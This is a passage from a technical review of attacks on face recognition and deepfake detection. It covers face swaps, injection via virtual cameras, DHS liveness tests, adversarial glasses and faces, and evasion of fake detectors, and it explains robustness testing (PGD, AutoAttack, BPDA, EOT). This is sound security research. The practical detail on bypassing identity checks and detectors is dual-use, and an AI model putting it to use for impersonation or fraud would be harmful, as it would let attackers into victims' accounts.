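| CosFace (research) | 81.3% | 87.2% |

The study mentions a Face++ threshold of 69.101, which corresponds to a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, according to the company's interface. If that rate applies, a face swap was almost 10,000 times as likely to pass as a random stranger.

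An impostor can do better than a random stranger, though, by choosing a victim who looks similar. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 systems that compare selfies with identity documents in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests of commercial products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that impostors from the same demographic group as the victim raised the median system's false acceptance rate 11-fold, and that only seven systems kept the rate acceptably low. One vendor, Shufti, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. If the 11-fold increase also held for Face++, such an impostor would pass about 0.11% of the time, and a face swap would still be about 900 times as likely to succeed.

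The swap rates are probably higher than a real attack would achieve, because Wang and colleagues compared each swap with the same photograph they had made it from. A bank would hold a different photograph of the customer, with different lighting and perhaps a younger face. However, FaceShifter and SimSwap date from 2019 and 2020, so the attacker in this test did not have the best tools.

Visible flaws rarely stopped a generated face from matching. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues applied an older protective method that distorts the output of two face-editing networks. The distortions were obvious, yet the commercial services still matched over 93% of the images to the person. Face matchers evidently tolerate signs of forgery as well as the poor image quality that helps morphs get through.

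### Is a fake better than a photograph?

A matcher that sees only one picture will also accept a real photograph of the victim, which is easier to get than a deepfake. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which printed photographs and replayed videos got past matchers more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions, one of which was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. So face swaps fool matchers mostly because of a weakness unrelated to generative models.

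Masks have done less well. In a study with custom silicone masks of eight people, the highest acceptance rate on two commercial systems was 28.20%, at a threshold that accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The masks failed at a stricter threshold that accepted 0.01%. A stricter threshold helps against masks because they are poor copies of the face. It helps less against face swaps, as the overlap in Šalko and colleagues' scores shows.

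Generated faces are more useful against a face matcher when the attacker has no photograph of the victim or when the threshold is very strict. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked Amazon's Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. Their attacker could submit up to 100 queries per victim and learn from each returned confidence score. The attack impersonated over 92% of the victims in the LFW photographs.

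A confidence of 99 can't be compared directly with the earlier thresholds because it isn't a false acceptance rate. For scale, Alibaba Cloud lists a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000 at the default threshold of one of its commercial matchers. At that rate, someone who used the 100 queries to try random strangers' faces would have about a 0.1% chance of success. But the attack depends on seeing the score, and an attacker would learn much less from a login page that returns only "accepted" or "rejected". The attack's queries also went directly to the matching service, without passing through a camera or liveness check.

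Wang and colleagues propose a defence against face swapping that users apply to their photographs before posting them. Software shifts each pixel by up to 9 of the 255 brightness steps, in directions that change the vector a matcher computes from the photograph. A swapping network that takes the identity from the altered photograph then draws somebody else. When the software used ArcFace to choose the changes, no more than 8% of the swaps matched the user on any of the six matchers. With FaceNet, the figure reached 23.8% on a research matcher and 16.7% on a commercial one, probably because the swapping networks contain a part similar to ArcFace.

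This defence can't protect photographs that are already online. The evidence that it is robust is also thin. Wang and colleagues tested it against blurring and compression, which they call adaptive attacks but which any careless attacker might apply. They did not train a network to swap faces despite the changes.

### From a matcher to an identity check

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks for a picture of an identity document and a selfie or short video. It then checks whether the document is genuine, whether the face matches its photo, and whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some systems also use injection attack detection, which looks for signs that the video did not come from the camera.

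An attacker who impersonates the holder of a real document has to pass all the checks on the face. The chance of doing so is

P(success) = P(liveness and injection checks pass) × P(match, given that they pass)

If 95% of face swaps match and 2% get past the other checks, the attack succeeds 1.9% of the time, so the matcher lowers the success rate only from 2% to 1.9%. The matcher is meant to stop a thief with the wrong face. Stopping a thief who has a good copy of the right face depends almost entirely on the liveness and injection checks.

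Those checks also give attackers a reason to use deepfakes. Šalko and colleagues reviewed the common uses of face recognition and concluded that deepfakes suit an attacker best where the system requires video, nobody watches the process, and there is time to prepare or try again. Opening a bank account online meets all three conditions. At a border gate, an officer would notice a traveller holding up a screen. Where a single uploaded photograph is enough, as at some online casinos, the attacker can use a real one and doesn't need a deepfake.

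Active liveness checks ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones analyse an ordinary picture or video. An attacker can in principle use reenactment to respond to an active check. Šalko and colleagues suggested asking users to wave a hand in front of their face, which made the face swaps of the time smear or vanish. They expected this to work for a few years, until developers of swapping tools fixed the problem.

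### How the standards score these checks

The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses separate error rates for attackers and real users. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as a live person. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it classifies as an attack. A vendor can lower either rate by raising the other, so either one alone is close to meaningless.

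The tester computes the APCER separately for each type of attack, such as one kind of print or mask, and uses the highest rate as the overall result, because an average would hide a weakness against one type. A detector that stops nine types completely but lets through 90% of attacks of a tenth type has an average error of only 9%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use only that type.

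Both rates describe the liveness detector alone. For a complete system, the standard defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks that pass the liveness check and also match the victim. The acceptance rates for prints and masks above are IAPARs, although the systems in those studies consisted mainly of a matcher. A quoted IAPAR of 90% can therefore describe a matcher tested without the liveness check it would have in deployment.

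The standard specifies how to measure and report results, but whoever buys or certifies the product sets the pass mark. A score of zero should also be reported with the number of attempts, because if none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, zero successes in 300 independent attempts are compatible with a rate of 1%. Attempts with the same mask on the same phone are hardly independent, so this bound may not hold for them.

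ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks shown to the camera, not video injected past it. Many liveness detectors look for traces of the object being shown, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the pixel pattern of a screen. Injected video has no such traces, so a low APCER doesn't show that a detector will catch injected deepfakes.

The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 fills this gap, and ISO has its own project on the subject, ISO/IEC 25456. The European specification separates the attack instrument (the false images, such as a face-swap video) from the attack method (the route by which they enter the system). Methods include virtual cameras, which are software that poses as a webcam, as well as modified phones and interception of data on its way to the server. Testers have to consider instruments and methods together, because a system may recognise a crude deepfake by its content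 but miss a good one, or block a well-known virtual camera but miss a new one.

Better generators weaken checks on a video's content, but not checks on its route into the system, such as whether it really comes from the phone's own camera. Route checks depend on the security of phones and browsers, where a single new trick can let through every attacker who learns it, so the percentage of attempts they block soon goes out of date.

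The simplest route is to substitute a virtual camera, which participants on common meeting platforms such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams can do without the others noticing, according to a DHS request for new technology described in Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams*. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a biometrics testing laboratory, said that injection detection and the standards-based tests for it are still maturing, as reported in Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks AI powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*.

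### What government tests have found

The most detailed public results on liveness checks come from DHS, which ran a technology demonstration and then the rally at a test facility in Maryland. Most vendors in the results are anonymous, though they can choose to identify themselves.

For the demonstration, DHS gathered 660 people, carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks and tested six active and 15 passive liveness systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system let 88% of them through. Error rates also varied considerably between smartphones.

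Real users had more trouble with the active systems. The median active system accepted 85% of them, and the range was 41% to 94%. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system made no errors with real users, and the worst accepted 62% of them. The active and passive tests were not quite the same, because the passive systems judged stored samples while the active ones worked on new captures, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

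In the later rally, DHS set a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* reports that the attacks included photographs, displays and masks. Three of the six active systems met the minimum threshold for stopping attacks. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum threshold for accepting real users, but only one met it for stopping attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* concludes that liveness detection is still far worse than face matching.

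The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3% of attacks, wrongly rejected 4.8% of real users and averaged 23 seconds per transaction. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users, just over the 5% limit.

Even at the better error rates, an attacker who can keep trying has a growing chance of success. At 1.7% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets past the liveness check is about 16%. A limit on attempts is therefore part of the defence, and the error rate for a single attempt doesn't reflect it.

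The document check may be easier to beat. An attacker who can forge a convincing identity document can put their own face on it, and the matcher and liveness check will then accept them even though both are working correctly. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that in the rally's document track, one of seven systems met the target for rejecting fakes, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents. A forged document lets an attacker sign up under an invented name or someone else's, but it does not let them into an existing account that already has the victim's face on file.

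The three tracks of the rally tested matching between real people, physical documents and presentation attacks, so they do not give a rate for injected deepfakes. DHS is now extending the tests to explicitly cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). For now, the public evidence shows that generated faces often fool face matchers that have no liveness check, and that mostly conventional attacks get past liveness checks much less often, at rates that vary widely. Multiplying the two rates would not give the success rate for injected deepfakes, because the liveness figures come from attacks that pass through a camera, which injection bypasses.

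NIST is also testing deepfake detectors, in *GenAI: Deepfakes 2026*, but that test is aimed at forensics. An identity check has to decide within seconds, often on compressed video from a cheap phone, whereas a forensic investigator has time to examine a file.

### Evidence from actual fraud

Companies that sell identity checks often publish figures on the growth of deepfake fraud. These are weak evidence, because a company can count only the attempts that it detected, and only among its own customers. The count is roughly

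detected attempts = number of checks × share that are attacks × share of attacks detected

All three factors can change from year to year. Suppose a vendor handles a million checks, 1% of them are attacks, and its software detects 40% of those. It reports 4,000 deepfakes, and the other 6,000 succeed. The next year its software detects 80%, and everything else stays the same. The vendor now reports 8,000 deepfakes, a rise of 100%, although the number of attacks hasn't changed and successful fraud has dropped by two thirds.

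The count would also rise if the vendor gained a customer in a heavily attacked business, such as online gambling or cryptocurrency, or if one attacker submitted the same video a thousand times. A large percentage increase may also start from a very small number. The count would be a poor measure of fraud even if the vendor had no commercial interest in alarming figures.

Vendors may also mean different things by "deepfake". Some could count any injected video, including a real recording of the victim, while others count only faces that a network has generated. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) describes a taxonomy of selfie fraud from the identity-check company Persona and the University at Buffalo, meant to give the industry a common language. If vendors adopt it, their counts will be easier to compare but will still leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

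Individual cases can at least show that an attack works outside the laboratory. Reports from China in early 2021 described tax fraudsters who turned stolen photographs of faces into deepfake videos. They used a phone with a hijacked camera to feed the videos into the face recognition step of a government system for issuing tax invoices. This was an injection attack, and it succeeded against a deployed system that asked for video. Šalko and colleagues, citing press coverage, put the fraud at $76.2 million. That sum measures what the false invoices were worth to the fraudsters, not how many attempts the system rejected before one succeeded.

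## Do the networks that match faces and detect fakes withstand adversarial changes?

A face swap contains the victim's face, so a matcher that accepts it has at least recognised the right person. An adversarial example looks to a human like the attacker, or like some other unremarkable photograph, yet the matcher computes a vector close to the victim's. The attacker starts from a photograph x, takes a photograph y of the target, and searches for a small change δ that raises

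s(M(x + δ), M(y))

where M is the matcher and s is the cosine similarity. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition, which researchers call dodging, lowers s(M(x + δ), M(x)) instead. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences for face recognition, describes impersonation as generally the harder of the two.

The attacker typically has to turn the vector only about 14° towards the victim's, because the vectors of two unrelated people are usually about 90° apart and ArcFace's threshold of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of 76°. If the vector turns straight towards the victim's, it still has a cosine of 0.97 with the original photograph's vector, so the matcher would accept the altered picture as either person. Real changes to pixels are less precise, but the attacker has a good deal of room for error.

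### Printed glasses

In 2016 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University altered photographs of celebrities to fool a network that recognised 2,622 of them. With full access to the network, they succeeded in every attempt at dodging (being identified as anyone else) and impersonation (being identified as a chosen person). They changed each pixel on the face by an average of 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. But printing and scanning a picture introduces an average error of about 23 steps, so changes this small would be lost in print.

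To fool a camera, the team confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, where strong colours do not look out of place. They looked for printable colours that worked across many photographs of the wearer. Three of the researchers then wore the printed glasses in front of two networks, one that chose among 10 known people and one that chose among 143. Each avoided recognition in at least 80% of the images, though one needed larger frames.

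Impersonation success depended heavily on who was imitating whom. Of the six pairings, two worked in every image, two in about 88% of images and two in about 16%. Adding a confidence threshold that kept false acceptances at or below 0.4% left the first two at 100% but cut the other four to 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%. The conditions favoured the attackers, who stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression in a room without outside windows.

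In 2019 the group trained a GAN's generator to draw patterns for the glasses that both resembled real eyewear and fooled the face network. The network identified people wearing the printed glasses as the target in about 70% of video images, compared with 31% for the 2016 method. For some pairings, though, the researchers had to try up to four targets before one worked, and in four of the 12 successful pairings no image passed a stricter confidence threshold. People who saw the designs on a screen judged 47% of the generated designs and 61% of the real ones to be real.

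The 2019 experiments also included a separate network that detects adversarial images. On people it had not seen in training, it caught every attack of the kind it had learned from and raised no false alarms. The researchers then trained the generator to fool both this detector and the face network. Dodging still succeeded in every digital attempt and impersonation in at least 90%. The only drawback for the attacker was that the glasses looked slightly less natural. The detector's perfect score against known attacks therefore did not show that it would stop attacks trained to evade it.

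### Attacks on matchers the attacker has never seen

The networks in those experiments picked a name from a short list, and the attacker usually knew their weights. Banks and employers use matchers that compare vectors, and an attacker usually has to rely on attacks that transfer from other matchers. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, therefore varies what the attacker knows about the target's training data and architecture.

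Attacks vary widely in how well they transfer from one matcher to another. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) compared several methods on 1,000 pairs of faces from LFW. One older method, which changes the image as little as possible, succeeded every time on the matchers used to craft the attack but only 7% to 9% of the time on three others. Such small changes evidently exploit quirks of one matcher.

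Huang et al. instead train a generator to produce the change. A discriminator pushes the result to look like a real photograph, and a group of matchers measures how close its vector comes to the target's. The pictures fooled the three unseen matchers in 99.2%, 94.4% and 83.5% of pairs. The matchers' thresholds nominally accepted only 0.1% of strangers, but they accepted between 0.4% and 1.9% on another set of photographs.

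The variety of matchers in the training group affected transfer most. When the generator learned from FaceNet alone, 69% of its attacks transferred to MobileFace, a small matcher designed for phones. Adding three matchers with different loss functions raised this to 91%. Every unseen matcher in the main test shared a loss function with a matcher in the training group, so transfer rates may be lower for a matcher built on other principles.

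The next test gives some idea of this because it uses three commercial services whose designs are secret. The table shows how often each service matched the altered picture to the target, and how often it matched the picture to both the target and the original person.

| Service | Target, at 1 in 1,000 false acceptances | Both people, at 1 in 1,000 | Target, at 1 in 10,000 | Both people, at 1 in 10,000 |
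|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 93.5% | 89.6% | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | 88.2% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | 95.3% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 68.3% |

In the attack that Huang et al. have in mind, an employee submits a new photograph for the company's door system, altered to match both the employee and an outside accomplice. Like a morph, the false picture enters at enrolment, so a liveness check at the door doesn't help. The attack requires an insider and a system that accepts uploaded pictures. The rates in the table are probably too high for this scenario because, as with the face swaps, the test compared each altered picture with the same photographs used to make it.

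A stricter threshold helps, but not enough. If the threshold lets through 1 random stranger in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the attack on Tencent's service still succeeds 76.5% of the time, down from 88.2%.

### Adversarial faces from diffusion models

An attacker can also use a diffusion model to make the change. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator, to add noise to the source photograph and remove it again, while a small trainable add-on steers the result towards the target's vector. Three matchers are used to guide the add-on, and the attack is tested on a fourth that was held back. Across four such held-back matchers and two sets of portraits, the success rate averaged 84.86%, ranging from 62.63% on FaceNet to 95.03% on MobileFace.

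These rates look similar to those of Huang et al. but come from an easier test. The threshold allowed a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100, and some matchers exceeded that rate on these portraits. Before any attack, the matchers accepted an average of 4.31% of the source photographs as the target, and MobileFace accepted 13.60% on one set. Diffusion also accounts for only part of the success, since the best method that adds noise directly to the pixels reached 69.58% in the same comparison. An earlier diffusion method reached 82.85% and did better than DiffAttack on FaceNet.

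The more important difference is in how the picture looks. The image-quality scores in the two papers imply a typical change per pixel of about 15 brightness steps for DiffAttack and 6 for AdvFaceGAN. DiffAttack goes well beyond the usual limit of 8 steps, but it changes facial features smoothly instead of adding visible grain, and the structure of the picture stays almost the same. Passport offices and banks don't measure brightness steps, so a per-pixel limit is a poor description of what such an attacker can do undetected.

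Ahmadieh and Karimian also submitted some pictures to Face++ and show examples with scores of 76.6 and 76.1. Both are above 73.975, which Huang et al. list as the service's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000. But Ahmadieh and Karimian chose these examples and report no success rate for the service.

Other diffusion attacks alter the face in different ways. *Adv-TGD* (2026), by the same two researchers, uses a text description to guide the edit. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) produces a patch that covers part of the face and tests the patch by querying the matcher.

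### Evading fake detectors on purpose

A deepfake detector has two labels, "real" and "fake", so the attacker has only one boundary to cross. Researchers usually measure detectors by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. The AUC is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing.

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked one of the best detectors of the time, a convolutional network. Although it was trained on fakes from a single GAN, it could also recognise fakes from ten other generators. It also withstood blurring and compression, with an AUC above 0.94. The synthetic test images were not limited to faces.

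An attacker with white-box access could make half of the fakes pass as real by changing 1% of the pixels by one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Changing fewer than 11% of the pixels by the same amount made nearly all of the fakes pass. When the attacker could change every pixel by one step, the AUC fell to 0.0005. Adding the same visible patch to every fake, covering 1% of the image, reduced the AUC to 0.085.

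For the black-box attack, Carlini and Farid trained a cruder detector, with an AUC of only 0.85, and built adversarial examples against it. These examples reduced the target detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. A defender can't exploit an AUC below 0.5 by reversing the detector's verdicts, because the detector would then misclassify unaltered images.

Fake detectors were also more fragile than ordinary classifiers. Fooling this one took changes roughly ten times smaller than fooling a network with the same architecture that sorts photographs by their content. The average change followed the 8 × 8 grid that JPEG compression uses, so Carlini and Farid suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned to rely on compression traces in its training data. A fake detector has to rely on differences much fainter than the visible ones between cats and cars, and an attacker can erase or imitate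 them with equally faint changes.

The detector and generators in these results are now outdated, but later attacks follow the same pattern. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) cites attacks that cut the accuracy of leading detectors by about 70% to 99.9%. It also describes attacks on video detectors that survive common forms of compression, which matters because platforms and identity checks usually compress what they receive. Another attack it cites makes the statistics of fake images resemble those of real ones, and so transfers better between detectors.

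A real forger may not need adversarial changes. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes and the forger doesn't care which face is used, uploading ordinary fakes until one passes takes ten attempts on average. They also argue that whoever moves second has the advantage. A forger who can study a deployed detector keeps that advantage for hours or days, but an investigator who returns to the picture months later may know how the forger made it.

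Liveness detectors are in principle vulnerable to the same kind of attack, especially when the attacker injects video and so controls every pixel. An attacker who holds up a screen or a print has to make changes that survive the camera. The US government tests of liveness checks used conventional attacks that were not optimised against the detectors, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors resist adversarial examples. *AdvFAS* (2023) proposes a liveness detector designed to resist them.

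### Failing on new fakes without any attack

Detectors also miss fakes whose makers took no steps to evade them. Like morph detectors, they do worse on fakes made with unfamiliar software. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on a free checking site used mainly by journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. The table gives the AUC for video and images.

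| Detectors | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-source detectors, on their original test data | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |
| The same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.52–0.56 |
| The same detectors, retrained on 60% of it and tested on the rest | 0.56–0.82 | 0.56–0.73 |
| Best commercial detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The paper reports that the open-source detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though its listed video scores imply a fall closer to 41%. These percentages understate the decline because guessing already scores 0.5. The detectors lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing.

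None of the 22 commercial models, tested in their December 2024 versions, reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' conservative estimate of what trained human analysts can achieve. The best image model was right 99% of the time when it called a picture fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. A newsroom might find such a model useful, but at a bank it would let those forgeries through.

People had mostly sent in pictures and videos that they couldn't identify as real or fake, so the collection is harder than a random sample of what circulates online. Besides face swaps, it includes clips with one altered face among several real ones and clips with altered objects or places, which detectors designed for faces tend to overlook.

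Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average 21.3 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on the others. Retraining on similar videos shrank the gap to 5.4 points, which shows that a lack of such training had caused most of it. Image detectors improved much less, probably because there were too few images to learn from.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises several newer tests with similar results. On Chameleon, a set of community-made images that deceive people, leading detectors perform close to chance. A benchmark from the identity-check company Sumsub found that simple changes to image quality defeat most open-source detectors. Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes found that the tools performed worse than advertised.

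Evasion and ordinary failure are hard to tell apart only when image quality changes, because a forger can compress a picture on purpose and a messaging app compresses every picture. Otherwise, the two failures need different remedies. Fresh training data can restore much of the accuracy lost on new generators for a while, but it does little against an attacker who uses the gradient of the retrained detector. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked had handled unfamiliar generators better than most, yet changes of one brightness step still fooled it.

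### Defences that researchers have tried on faces

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against it, was the most effective of the defences that *RobFR* compared on face matchers. It took a lot of computation, however, and made the matchers less accurate on ordinary photographs, so an operator who keeps the false acceptance rate fixed will have to reject more genuine users. Larger networks were usually more robust too.

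Later attacks have weakened that protection. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022) introduced a method that made attacks built on other matchers transfer more often to four adversarially trained ones, including versions of FaceNet and MobileFace. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a similar improvement for both impersonation and dodging. These attacks were built without access to the defended matcher's gradients. An attacker with that access should do at least as well, so the measured success rates are a minimum.

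The other main approach is purification with a diffusion model. The system adds some noise to the incoming face image to hide the adversarial change, and the model then removes the noise and the change together. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), which proposes a defence for face authentication, notes that a fixed amount of noise may not hide a large change, and that diffusion purification also fails against adaptive attacks and some black-box ones. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers have broken such defences by following the gradient through the whole purification process.

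Choosing the noise level is especially difficult for faces. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after the model has redrawn its fur, but a face matcher depends on details that distinguish one person from another. Enough noise to mask a large adversarial change will also erase some of those details, and the model will then fill them in with a plausible face that may belong to nobody in the database. Changes made by attacks like DiffAttack may be even harder to remove, because they come from a diffusion model and already look like plausible facial features.

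*FaceCat* (2024) uses a diffusion model to reject false faces rather than clean them. A classifier takes features from the middle layers of this face-generating model and estimates whether the input is a real face. This single detector is meant to catch both spoofed and adversarial faces. Although the features come from a generative model, the decision is discriminative, because the system never compares how probable the image is under "real" and under "fake".

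No one appears to have published a test of a true generative classifier on face matching or spoof detection under adaptive attack. For matching, the obstacle is partly practical, because the classifier would need a model of p(x|y) for every enrolled person, often from a single photograph, and would have to evaluate it within seconds. Spoof detection looks more feasible because it needs only one model of live faces and one of spoofs, though a new kind of mask would fit neither.

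Direct comparisons of discriminative classifiers and generative models therefore use images other than faces. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), for example, turns a diffusion model into a classifier and tests its robustness on standard object-recognition images. A good result on those images doesn't establish that the method would be robust at matching faces.

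## How is resistance to adversarial attack measured, and how do the measurements go wrong?

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values, one for each of three colours at 32 × 32 pixels. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can set each value to any of 17 levels, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images, far too many to try. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, which means that no efficient method is known. Any adversarial example that the tester's attack misses makes the measured figure too high, so the figure is an upper bound:

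true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack so far

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but that bound is often far below the true value.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basis of most modern tests. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a way to maximise a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. The attack repeats one update:

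xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y))]

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at 100 and the budget is 8 brightness steps, Π keeps it between 92 and 108 however many times the loop runs.

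The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, which would be enough if the loss were linear. Because the loss curves, PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It usually begins at a random point within the budget and may restart from others in case the first run gets stuck at a low local maximum. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

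This has held up fairly well for networks trained the way theirs was, but not for other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the correct label's score is 2 points ahead of the next. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, the classifier still picks the same label for every image, but the lead is now 200, and the second label's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

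### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, each time resuming from the best image so far.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on the "difference of logits ratio". In its basic form this loss is −(z_y − z′)/(z₁ − z₃), where z_y is the correct label's score, z′ is the best score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
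- **FAB** also follows gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's tests, at a budget of about 8/255.

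| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

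Any of these attacks can fail badly when used alone. Someone who ran only APGD-CE would conclude that the third model was by far the most robust, when it had no robustness. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure than the developers had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. Its founders chose AutoAttack because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, had lowered nearly every published accuracy figure, and has no settings for a defence's developer to choose. They also encourage outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found for each defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

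AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein themselves say. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack is also unreliable for some kinds of defence, so RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make the gradient harder to follow.

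### How defences hide their gradients

Gradient masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Some of these defences contain a step that can't be differentiated. "Thermometer encoding" replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' own attack.

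Athalye and colleagues got around the encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, and accuracy dropped to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

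BPDA is even simpler against a defence that cleans the image first. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. It works only on the backward pass; when Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack became much weaker or failed.

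Randomness hides the gradient differently. If a defence resizes or adds noise to each image at random, the gradient from one run is specific to that run, and the next run may undo the attack. The remedy is to average over k random versions tᵢ of the defence, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

gradient ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

One team defended a network by randomly resizing and padding its inputs. They considered it computationally impossible for an attack to account for many of these random choices, and their own strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random choices reduced the accuracy to zero.

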